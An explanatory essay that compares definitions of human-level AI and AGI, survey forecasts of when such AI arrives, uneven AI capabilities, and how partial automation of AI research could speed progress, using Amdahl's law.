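# Definitions of human-level AI and the partial automation of research they miss

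## What "human-level AI" has been taken to mean

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence with the whole range of human abilities, unlike the computers that have beaten people at single tasks, such as arithmetic, for decades. Many writers treat the term as a synonym for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI has its own definition. Forecasters try to predict the year in which such a machine will exist.

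Human-level AI has no agreed definition, but most definitions in use count a machine as human-level only when it matches people at every task on some list, or very nearly every task. AI research also consists of many tasks, and a machine that does a good part of them may speed up the development of its successors while still failing at the rest. It is therefore an open question whether the usual definitions mark the point at which AI starts to change quickly, and the answer depends partly on their exact wording.

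### The main wordings

The loosest definition comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that Katja Grace leads. Its reference page on the term describes human-level AI as AI that can "reproduce everything a human can do, approximately" (AI Impacts, 2014). The page lists what this leaves open, including how much the AI costs to run, which skills matter, how close the reproduction must be, and whether anyone must have built it. People who use the term usually have economically valuable skills in mind and do not care whether the machine looks human.

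AI Impacts uses a more precise definition in its surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. They also asked about full automation of labour, which they define as the point at which unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

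OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The forecaster Ajeya Cotra quotes this definition in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, alongside Wikipedia's, which requires AI to match or surpass people at virtually all cognitive tasks. She quoted them in a dispute with the commentator Dean Ball around the start of 2026. Ball had claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because the model still could not do a number of useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. Both of them could use the model, so their disagreement suggests that the word "most" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

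A question on the forecasting site Metaculus replaces the list of jobs with a two-hour exam. Three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, from top-25 research universities. All participants may use the internet but may not consult another person, and the interviewers design the questions to favour the humans. A disinterested party marks the answers blind. The Metaculus question resolves positively if the machine outscores at least two of the three students before 2040.

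The most detailed definition is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

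### Four choices behind each definition

Definitions of human-level AI differ on which tasks count, which humans the machine is compared with, what it can cost, and whether it must already be in use or only be possible.

| Definition | Tasks | Human comparison | Cost | Feasible or in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI (AI Impacts) | Everything a human can do, approximately | A human | Open | Open |
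| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Below human cost | Feasible |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Below human cost | Feasible |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Most economically valuable work | Humans | Not stated | Not stated |
| Metaculus exam | Two hours of exam questions | Three graduate students | Not stated | A machine must sit the exam |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times human cost | On sale |

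The biggest disagreement about which tasks to include is over manual work, which HLMI covers and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI does not. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected most of 39 individual tasks to become feasible within ten years but expected wiring a new home to take 17, so a definition that includes electricians' work could well take longer to meet. A definition can also be too broad. AI Impacts gives the example of a few diners who insist on human waiters. Their preference would make no practical difference, yet it would keep AI from meeting a definition that required machines to replace people in all economically useful skills. According to the same page, people sometimes call AI human-level with respect to a narrower set of abilities, such as the ability to do further AI research.

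HLMI refers only to "human workers", which could mean average workers or the best ones. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave the acronym another meaning in an earlier survey, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) keeps the standard that went with it, performance at least as good as that of "a typical human". The 90th-percentile professional is a much harder standard. It in effect describes a composite person who is in the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and architects at once, and nobody alive could meet it. Fixing the comparison at 2025 performance makes the standard easier in one respect, because professionals who work with AI may improve, which would raise a standard that tracked their current performance.

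Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguishes a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any price from one that does so at the price of a human. People tend to conflate the two, but Grace argues that the first could plausibly arrive years before the second. AI Impacts considers the any-cost version the relevant one for how people will react to such a machine, and the human-cost version the relevant one for the labour market and rapid economic growth. Cost conditions also produce odd cases. If machines gave slightly worse haircuts than people do, but so cheaply that every hairdresser lost their job, HLMI would still not have arrived, because it requires machines to be better as well as cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's cap of five times human cost excludes a system that a laboratory might be willing to run at ten times the salary of the researcher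 it replaces.

Definitions also differ in whether they depend on AI being deployed. The HLMI wording concerns only what machines could do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He puts a 50% chance on a gap of under ten years. Cotra prefers a milestone that depends on deployment, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots they need, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She considers the dependence on deployment an advantage because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as the technology allows. Someone who expects a long diffusion gap inside the AI industry would disagree with her about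 the date even if they agreed about the capabilities.

### The lowest score decides

HLMI has a simple logical form. Let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ stand for the machine's performance at each of *n* tasks, divided by the performance of human workers at the same task, so that a score of 1 means parity. HLMI requires

min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ) > 1

and a parallel condition on cost, with the machine cheaper than the worker at every task. The average plays no part. A system that scores 50 at nine tasks and 0.9 at the tenth fails, while a system that scores 1.01 at all ten passes. A definition of this kind is an all-tasks threshold: AI meets it only when it matches or beats people at every task on the list, so a single lasting weakness can delay it for as long as the weakness lasts.

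The definition of full automation of labour has the same form, with occupations in place of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's version is slightly looser. It requires the machine to beat the 90th-percentile professional at at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every occupation. A machine that falls short at a fifth of these tasks in law does not qualify, however well it does in accounting.

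OpenAI's wording departs further from the pattern. It requires only "most" work, so a machine could be hopeless at a large minority of jobs and still qualify. The phrase "highly autonomous" makes the definition somewhat stricter, since a system that regularly needs a person for one step of a job is hardly autonomous at that job. The Metaculus exam uses overall scores, so strong physics can make up for weak mathematics. But interviewers who want the humans to win will look for whatever the machine does badly, which makes the result depend more on its weakest areas.

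Requiring a machine to be at least as good as a human at everything avoids the problem of weighing one skill against another. AI Impacts considered a looser definition, a machine that is "competitive with a human" overall, better at some things and worse at others, but found this hard to define meaningfully. Price is not a suitable measure of overall worth, because companies already pay more for some machines than for an employee, and by that measure a microscope might count as superhuman. AI Impacts warned that, under the strict definition, predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies.

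There is slight evidence of what happens when a definition drops the word "every". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian trade-press report, covers a poll of AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the 103 respondents, 23 (22.3%) thought AGI already existed, but the poll is too small to say much about the field.

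### How far the wording moves the dates

The AI Impacts surveys offer much better evidence, because they put the HLMI question and the full-automation question to researchers from the same pool. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents for the four rounds. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey round | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
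|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Most of these figures come from Grace and colleagues. The 2016 date for full automation is based on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the researchers' average forecast gave it a 50% chance within 122 years. The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

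Each respondent in the 2023 round gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average crossed 50%, which was 2047. Commentators often call such dates medians, which is not quite right, because the typical respondent need not have named that year.

The two questions produced dates 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in December 2024. Over the eight years spanned by all four rounds, which include the release of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved by 19 years. The choice of question has therefore affected the date about three times as much as AI progress over that period.

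This gap is strange because the two wordings seem to describe nearly the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they offer some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Respondents who got the other question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when they would be feasible, despite the instructions. If this last explanation accounts for most of the gap, the later date is partly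 a forecast of how fast society will adopt machines.

The forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For HLMI, the first format gave a 50% chance in 17 years and the second in 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate and weight the two equally, so the 2047 date is something of a compromise. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that AI experts have no track record in predicting AGI, which leaves little basis for checking their calibration.

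In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. The panel then estimated when this would happen if it happens at all. The experts' median for this conditional date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by the median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 without the condition, and the same method puts even odds somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is only a guide, because medians across a group do not strictly multiply. For superforecasters, the conditional median was 2047.

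The panel's date of 2050 and the HLMI date of 2042 rest on different definitions, so the eight-year gap does not show that the panel is more sceptical. Leaving out physical work should make the panel's date earlier, while the 90th-percentile standard and the need to persuade half of a panel should make it later. The panel may also underestimate the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR had already recorded 3.1 hours by 8 May, but one near-term benchmark is weak evidence about the 2040s.

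Similar dates can also be forecasts of different things. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a late posting of Müller and Bostrom's survey from more than a decade earlier, gives 2040 as the overall median for a 50% chance of HLMI, within two years of the answer from December 2024. The older forecast is for a machine as good as a typical human, whereas the newer one is for a machine that is better and cheaper than human workers at every task. The similar dates therefore don't show that expert opinion has hardly moved.

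### AI research, effective compute and takeoff

AI research here means the work of making better AI models. It starts with an idea, such as a change to the way a model learns from its data. Somebody turns the idea into code and runs it as an experiment, usually on a model much smaller than the one the laboratory wants to build. The experiment occupies specialised chips for hours or weeks. Researchers study the results, drop most of the ideas, and combine the rest in a large training run. People or AI systems supply the ideas, code and judgement, while the chips supply the computing power. If a team has more ideas than its chips can test at once, some have to wait.

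Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of one input: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least, though they estimated substantial effects for all five. Suspiciously many answers were exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some people misread the question. The survey also asked when AI would be able to do specific research tasks. As of 2023, respondents gave at least even odds that AI could download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. They expected it to take 12 years before AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 19 before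 it could research and write one.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, or *E* = *C* × *A*. If a new training method reaches the same test results with half the computation, *A* doubles, which helps a laboratory as much as doubling its chips. If the laboratory also triples its computing power, effective compute rises sixfold. The measure is useful because it puts the work of researchers, who mostly raise *A*, on the same scale as spending and chip production, which raise *C*. It is a simplification because some improvements help only in very large models, in which case the two factors are not independent.

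Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a stated starting level to a far higher one, and its speed is measured by how long that period lasts. A forecast needs to state both levels, because "a fast takeoff" could mean two years from HLMI to machines far beyond any human, or two years from something much weaker to HLMI. Forecasters have often measured takeoff from the point when AI can do all tasks. Grace and colleagues, for example, framed their question about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, around what would happen after HLMI. Under that convention, if AI speeds up research before it can do every task, that speedup counts as happening before takeoff.

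## How one missing skill delays the threshold

The size of that early speedup depends partly on how long AI remains good at some research tasks and poor at others. An all-tasks threshold would summarise AI's skills fairly if they all reached human level in the same month, but so far they have developed unevenly. Many writers call these capabilities "jagged" because one system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

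### The slowest skill sets the date

Grace mainly objects to the term "human-level" because of this unevenness. If an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, it will be far past human level at many of them by the time it has the full set. For example, a human-level AI built in 2015, when she was writing, would have been much better at arithmetic than people are. She thinks the term misleads because it suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing. A machine that qualified would be at least as skilled as a person in every way, and most people would call that extremely superhuman. AI Impacts likewise expects the first human-level system to be superhuman in practice.

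The argument is easy to put in symbols. Let *t*ᵢ be the year in which the machine's score at task *i* reaches 1, the level of human workers. Leaving cost aside, the machine reaches HLMI in the year

*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Faster progress at any task other than the last one does not change *T*. Adding a task to the list can delay *T* but cannot bring it forward. By year *T*, the machine has been above human level at every other task *i* for *T* − *t*ᵢ years, and has probably improved during that time.

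These gaps may be wide, because what is hard for people is often not what is hard for machines. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that moving around is easy for people but difficult for computers, while chess turned out to be much easier for computers. They explain the paradox by evolution, which made people very good at whatever their survival depended on. A list of everything people can do will include many tasks that are easy for people for this reason but hard for machines.

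Grace's argument assumes that the skills develop independently, though. Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that people who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at the others. Something similar may hold for machines, since a better training method can improve many skills at once. In that case the dates *t*ᵢ would be close together and the delay would be short.

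### Ten research skills

An invented example shows why the delay matters for AI research. Suppose the research takes ten skills, such as reading papers, writing code, finding bugs and analysing results, and a competent human researcher scores 1 at each. A machine scores 5 at nine of them and 0.4 at the tenth, choosing experiments worth running. Its average score is (9 × 5 + 0.4) / 10 = 4.54, but its lowest is 0.4.

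This machine is less than half as good as a person by the all-tasks standard and more than four times as good by the average. Neither number measures how much research a laboratory would get done with the machine, because that depends on whether somebody can supply the tenth skill. If a researcher with good judgement picks the experiments and the machine does everything else, its weakness does little harm, and the work speeds up by an amount that depends on how long the choosing takes. If the laboratory has to leave the machine alone, perhaps because such choices come up hundreds of times a day, the machine will run a lot of well-built experiments that were not worth running. Its scores are the same in both cases. The definition of HLMI excludes the first arrangement because it covers only "unaided machines".

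The score of 0.4 is also ambiguous. It could mean that the machine chooses experiments as well as a person but takes two and a half times as long, in which case the laboratory can wait or run several copies. It could also mean that the machine chooses badly, and then waiting or running more copies wouldn't help much.

Suppose that the tenth skill improves by 20% a year. It reaches human level after just over five years. By then, the other nine skills are at 12.5 times human level if they improve at the same rate, or about 38 times if they improve by 50% a year. These growth rates are made up, and a single breakthrough in the tenth skill could cut the five years to one. But a forecaster who starts measuring takeoff at HLMI leaves out this period, however long it is, when the laboratory already has a machine at least five times as good as its staff at nine of the ten skills.

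The same problem affects other predictions about human-level AI. A machine's lack of a skill is reassuring only if the effect in question requires that skill. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI as the paper defines it. One can engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Another can plan and carry out complex cyber campaigns against power grids or financial systems. The paper's tests for AGI include saying which of two notes is higher and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A machine could fail both tests and still be able to produce such a pathogen or carry out such a campaign.

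The list also includes "Recursive AI", which can do all of AI research and development and so produce markedly better systems without human input. This is closer to what matters for takeoff than AGI is, because it doesn't require music or mouse control. But it still requires a system to do every task on a list, though a shorter one. The machine with ten research skills would not qualify, even though it could already be speeding up a laboratory that used it well.

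### What chess and Go programs did without

A laboratory can also get around a missing skill without a person's help if the machine's other strengths make up for it. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations before each move. The best grandmasters very likely still had a better feel for a position, so Deep Blue might well have failed a test that required it to match every one of a grandmaster's skills, even in the year it won. Today, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest player of all time.

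Go is a stranger example, because a flaw remained in programs that were far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker followed the normal rules, but it trained only against KataGo, so it learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes and learned little about Go in general. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings that would beat any human player.

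The attacking program's main trick was to lure KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. The program itself loses to amateurs, which confirms that it found a specific weakness rather than becoming a better player. More search helped KataGo, but the program still won 72% of the games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

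Retraining did not remove the flaw either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* prompted KataGo's developer to train the program on positions from such attacks, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained program. A new version of the ring attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. After the developer added more positions to the training, another new version of the attack won 56% against the May 2024 program, even though KataGo searched far more deeply in those games. The lower win rates suggest that the training made attacks harder to find.

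In ordinary games of Go, KataGo's inability to recognize when a ring of stones was in danger had almost no effect on its results, so a machine can be far better than people at a whole activity while lacking what looks like a basic part of it. Against an opponent that looked for this weakness, KataGo lost most of its games. How much a missing skill matters therefore depends on how often the work exposes it. AI research usually has no opponent who studies the machine's mistakes, but a laboratory that used one model for thousands of experiments would repeat the model's weaknesses in all of them, and might not know it. KataGo's training, in which it played against itself, had not removed its flaw.

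### Whether search could replace research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to predict which problems and experiments will be worth the effort, and it is a common candidate for the tenth skill. The chess case suggests that a machine with poor taste could make up for it by trying every promising idea and keeping the ones that work.

This carries over only in part, because trying things takes far less time and computing power in a board game. A Go program can try a move in its own calculations, the rules determine exactly what position follows, and at the end of the game everyone agrees who won. An AI experiment can occupy expensive chips for weeks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher with good taste finds something useful in one experiment out of five, and a machine with poor taste in one out of fifty. If each experiment uses $10,000 of computing power,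 a useful result costs the researcher $50,000 and the machine $500,000. Even if the machine writes the code for all fifty experiments in an afternoon, running them still costs $500,000.

At $100 per experiment, the machine's useful result would cost only $5,000, and few laboratories would care about its taste. The need for taste therefore depends heavily on whether cheap tests on small models predict results in large ones. Search can probably replace much of taste if they do, but otherwise someone has to choose which large experiments to run, because no laboratory could run ten million of them before making a decision. Someone also has to judge whether a surprising result is a real improvement or a measurement error, because research has no definitive final score as Go does.

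Wide reading might also substitute for some taste. A machine that has read far more papers than any person might reject a bad idea because somebody had already tried it. Nobody can tell without testing how much of taste this would replace. Chess and Go are therefore weak evidence that machines could soon do research without people. They are better evidence that a job doesn't necessarily require all the skills human experts use to do it. Under partial automation, where AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest, a laboratory can leave matters of taste to its researchers.

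### Scoring by degrees

If the trouble comes from a pass mark that one weak skill can block, an obvious repair is to give marks for partial success. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, moved in this direction in 2024, when he said that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", a remark that appears in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

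*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), had already proposed rating AI on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better, "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Narrow systems are rated separately, and Deep Blue is Exceptional among them. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, so they rated as Emerging AGI overall.

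This scale improves on a single threshold by naming stages that HLMI ignores. Its creators recommend that developers document the mixture of levels within each model. They also note that the order in which a system gains skills can affect safety. A system that knows a lot of chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics may be dangerous, and one that learns how to learn new skills may reach the next level sooner.

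But a general rating still requires a minimum performance on "most" tasks, and Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks this is. They expect a very high percentage, though probably not 100, since individual people are not good at everything either. The ten-skill machine's rating depends on that share. Suppose that a score of 5 beats every skilled adult. The machine is then Superhuman in general if the rule is 90% of tasks, but its tenth skill puts it below Competent if the rule is 95%, even though it is equally useful to a laboratory in both cases.

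Hendrycks and colleagues replace the levels with a percentage. They define AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide human mental ability into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth ten points. The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models, from 2023 and 2025.

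| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores don't show how the best systems of late 2026 perform, but they offer some evidence on whether skills improve together. Between the two models, scores rose in seven domains, by at least five points in three of them, and did not change in three others. This fits neither the idea that all skills improve at once nor the idea that each develops on its own, though two models from one company are a small sample.

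The total has the opposite fault from HLMI, because strengths in some domains can hide a complete failure in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their total "could be misleading", and compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. They say an AI with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

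Fourati connects the average and the minimum with a formula. The generalised mean of *n* scores is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

where the number *p* sets how far strengths may make up for weaknesses. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root.

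| Value of *p* | Ten-skill machine | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 4.54 | 27% | 58% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 3.88 | 0% | 16% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 2.33 | 0% | 0% |
| Minus infinity (lowest score) | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |

Fourati gets a single figure by averaging *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 average is one point above the total in the previous table. Anyone who reports one number for general intelligence has implicitly decided how far strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

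But the method is fragile when a score is zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one in a million. GPT-5's 16% depends partly on this choice. Replacing zeros with one in a thousand, which is no less reasonable, would give about 31%. Fourati also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles where one version scored about 18%. Percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance, so this is weak evidence.

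No value of *p* is right for every use of a machine. The low score should hardly count when a person supplies the missing skill, but it should count heavily when the machine works alone on something that needs all ten skills. The correct value depends on how the laboratory organises its work, so tests on the model alone cannot determine it.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a successor to its levels that largely avoids the single number. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, planning and social understanding. It proposes giving the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting what share of those adults the AI outperforms in each faculty. Such a profile would show the ten-skill machine's one serious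 weakness, which would be lost in a total.

For someone forecasting AI research, the main drawback is the comparison with adults in general, because laboratories do not hire a representative sample of adults. A machine could reason better than 90% of adults and still reason worse than most of the people whose work it is supposed to take over. Burnell and colleagues also point out a practical obstacle, which is that several faculties, including attention and learning, lack good tests.

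All these schemes measure how closely a machine resembles a person, or how far it exceeds one, not how much work it adds. Their creators mostly accept this. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues say that their tests cannot replace end-to-end trials on real work. On the Hendrycks score, GPT-5 would have gained four points for perfect hearing, voice and musical judgement, with next to no effect on AI research. It would have gained no points if a laboratory had found a good way for it to keep notes outside the model, though this could have helped greatly with long projects.

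Hendrycks and colleagues call tricks of the second kind "capability contortions". Their examples are feeding a model huge amounts of text because it cannot form new memories, and giving it a search tool because it recalls facts unreliably. They say these workarounds create a brittle illusion of general ability, and they doubt that long inputs can replace memory on tasks that take days or weeks. That is a fair complaint if the question is whether a machine has a mind like a person's, but for getting research done, a workaround is as good as the real skill for as long as it works. Measuring the machine's effect on research means comparing how much a laboratory produces with it and without it.

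### Learning speed in place of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would give up on generality. They argue that people are not general in any meaningful sense. In their view, people are good at the tasks that mattered to their ancestors and poor at most others, but cannot see their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that the human brain is extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory.

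In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. A test of learning speed has an advantage over a list of abilities because it does not have to cover every skill that might matter. They also point out that an AI does not have to be general to be extremely useful, which applies directly to the ten-skill machine. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, achieved its results by concentrating on one scientific task.

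The new definition still requires a system to be able to learn *any* task people can do, so a system fails if there is one task it cannot learn, just as it falls short of HLMI if there is one task it cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which non-human tasks are useful. Speed of learning is no better a measure of output than a percentage is. Learning tax law in an hour would add nothing to AI research, while a system that learned nothing after its training could add a great deal by writing excellent code for experiments.

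### Reasons to keep the term

"Human-level AI" is still a useful term. People outside the field understand it, or "AGI", without a long explanation, and a separate threshold for each possible effect would be hard to use in a speech or a newspaper. Using one term for all the thresholds did little harm when AI was far from every one of them, since a few years' difference between them hardly mattered to a forecast about the middle of the century. It does more harm as the thresholds get closer. A government that wants to act before AI speeds up AI research needs to know about that effect in particular.

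Forecasters also have a reason to keep the strict definition. AI Impacts can show how expectations have changed only because its surveys have asked about HLMI in the same words since 2016. Forecasts made under a better definition would not be comparable with the earlier ones. The strict definition is also informative once AI meets it. A laboratory with machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people no longer needs a person for any step of its research, whereas a claim about 90% of tasks leaves room for dispute about the other 10%.

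People who prefer a looser standard have never found a good one. "Competitive with a human" would include microscopes, and AI Impacts points out that a machine can be as valuable as a person without having any of the traits that make human-level AI interesting, such as agency or a tendency to put people out of work. Counting only research output solves this problem only partly, because microscopes add to that too. Biologists would get much less done without them. AI differs from a microscope in that it may take over more and more of the steps that now need a researcher, and measuring output at one moment does not show this.

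A partial list of skills also invites early claims of success, because a company can always find a set of tasks that its latest model does well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing language models were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics and carry out a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that range is not enough if the answers are not reliably correct. A threshold that requires all tasks is largely immune to such claims, because critics can refute them by finding one task at which the machine falls short.

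The usual way to avoid choosing skills to suit the result is to settle the list before testing the machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-domain definition with this advantage, because its structure comes from earlier psychological theory and nobody can narrow it after seeing the results without openly revising it. The same precaution would work for a list that covered only AI research. A laboratory could list its researchers' tasks before testing a new model, and then publish which of them still need a person.

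## How partly automated research becomes faster progress

A laboratory that knew how long its researchers spend on each task could estimate how much faster its research would go if AI took over some of those tasks. A first estimate needs only two numbers. The automated share, *f*, is the fraction of research work that AI can do, measured by the time people would take to do it. The speed-up, *s*, is how many times faster AI does this work than people would.

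### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project would take a team one year without AI. The team still needs 1 − *f* years for the tasks that AI cannot do, and AI needs *f*/*s* years for the rest. Dividing the original year by the new total gives

*M* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Here *M* is the labour multiplier, the number of times more work the same research staff does with AI than without it.

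The ten-skill machine from the previous section scores 5 at nine research skills and 0.4 at choosing experiments. Suppose each skill takes a tenth of a researcher's time, a score of 5 means working five times as fast at the same quality, and a person chooses the experiments. Then *f* is 0.9 and *s* is 5. The project takes 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 years, so the labour multiplier is about 3.6, even though the machine is far from HLMI.

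If the machine became 50 times as fast as a person at its nine tasks, the multiplier would rise to about 8.5, and at 500 times it would reach 9.8. It could never exceed 10, because choosing the experiments would still take a tenth of a year. When a share *f* of the work is automated, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

| Automated share *f* | Multiplier if *s* = 5 | Multiplier if *s* = 100 | Ceiling |
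|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 5 | 100 | None |

Automating the last few tasks matters much more when the machine is fast. At five times human speed, automating the final 10% of the work raises the multiplier only from 3.6 to 5. At 100 times human speed, it raises the multiplier from 9.2 to 100. The faster people expect machines to be, the better their reason for treating full automation as a turning point.

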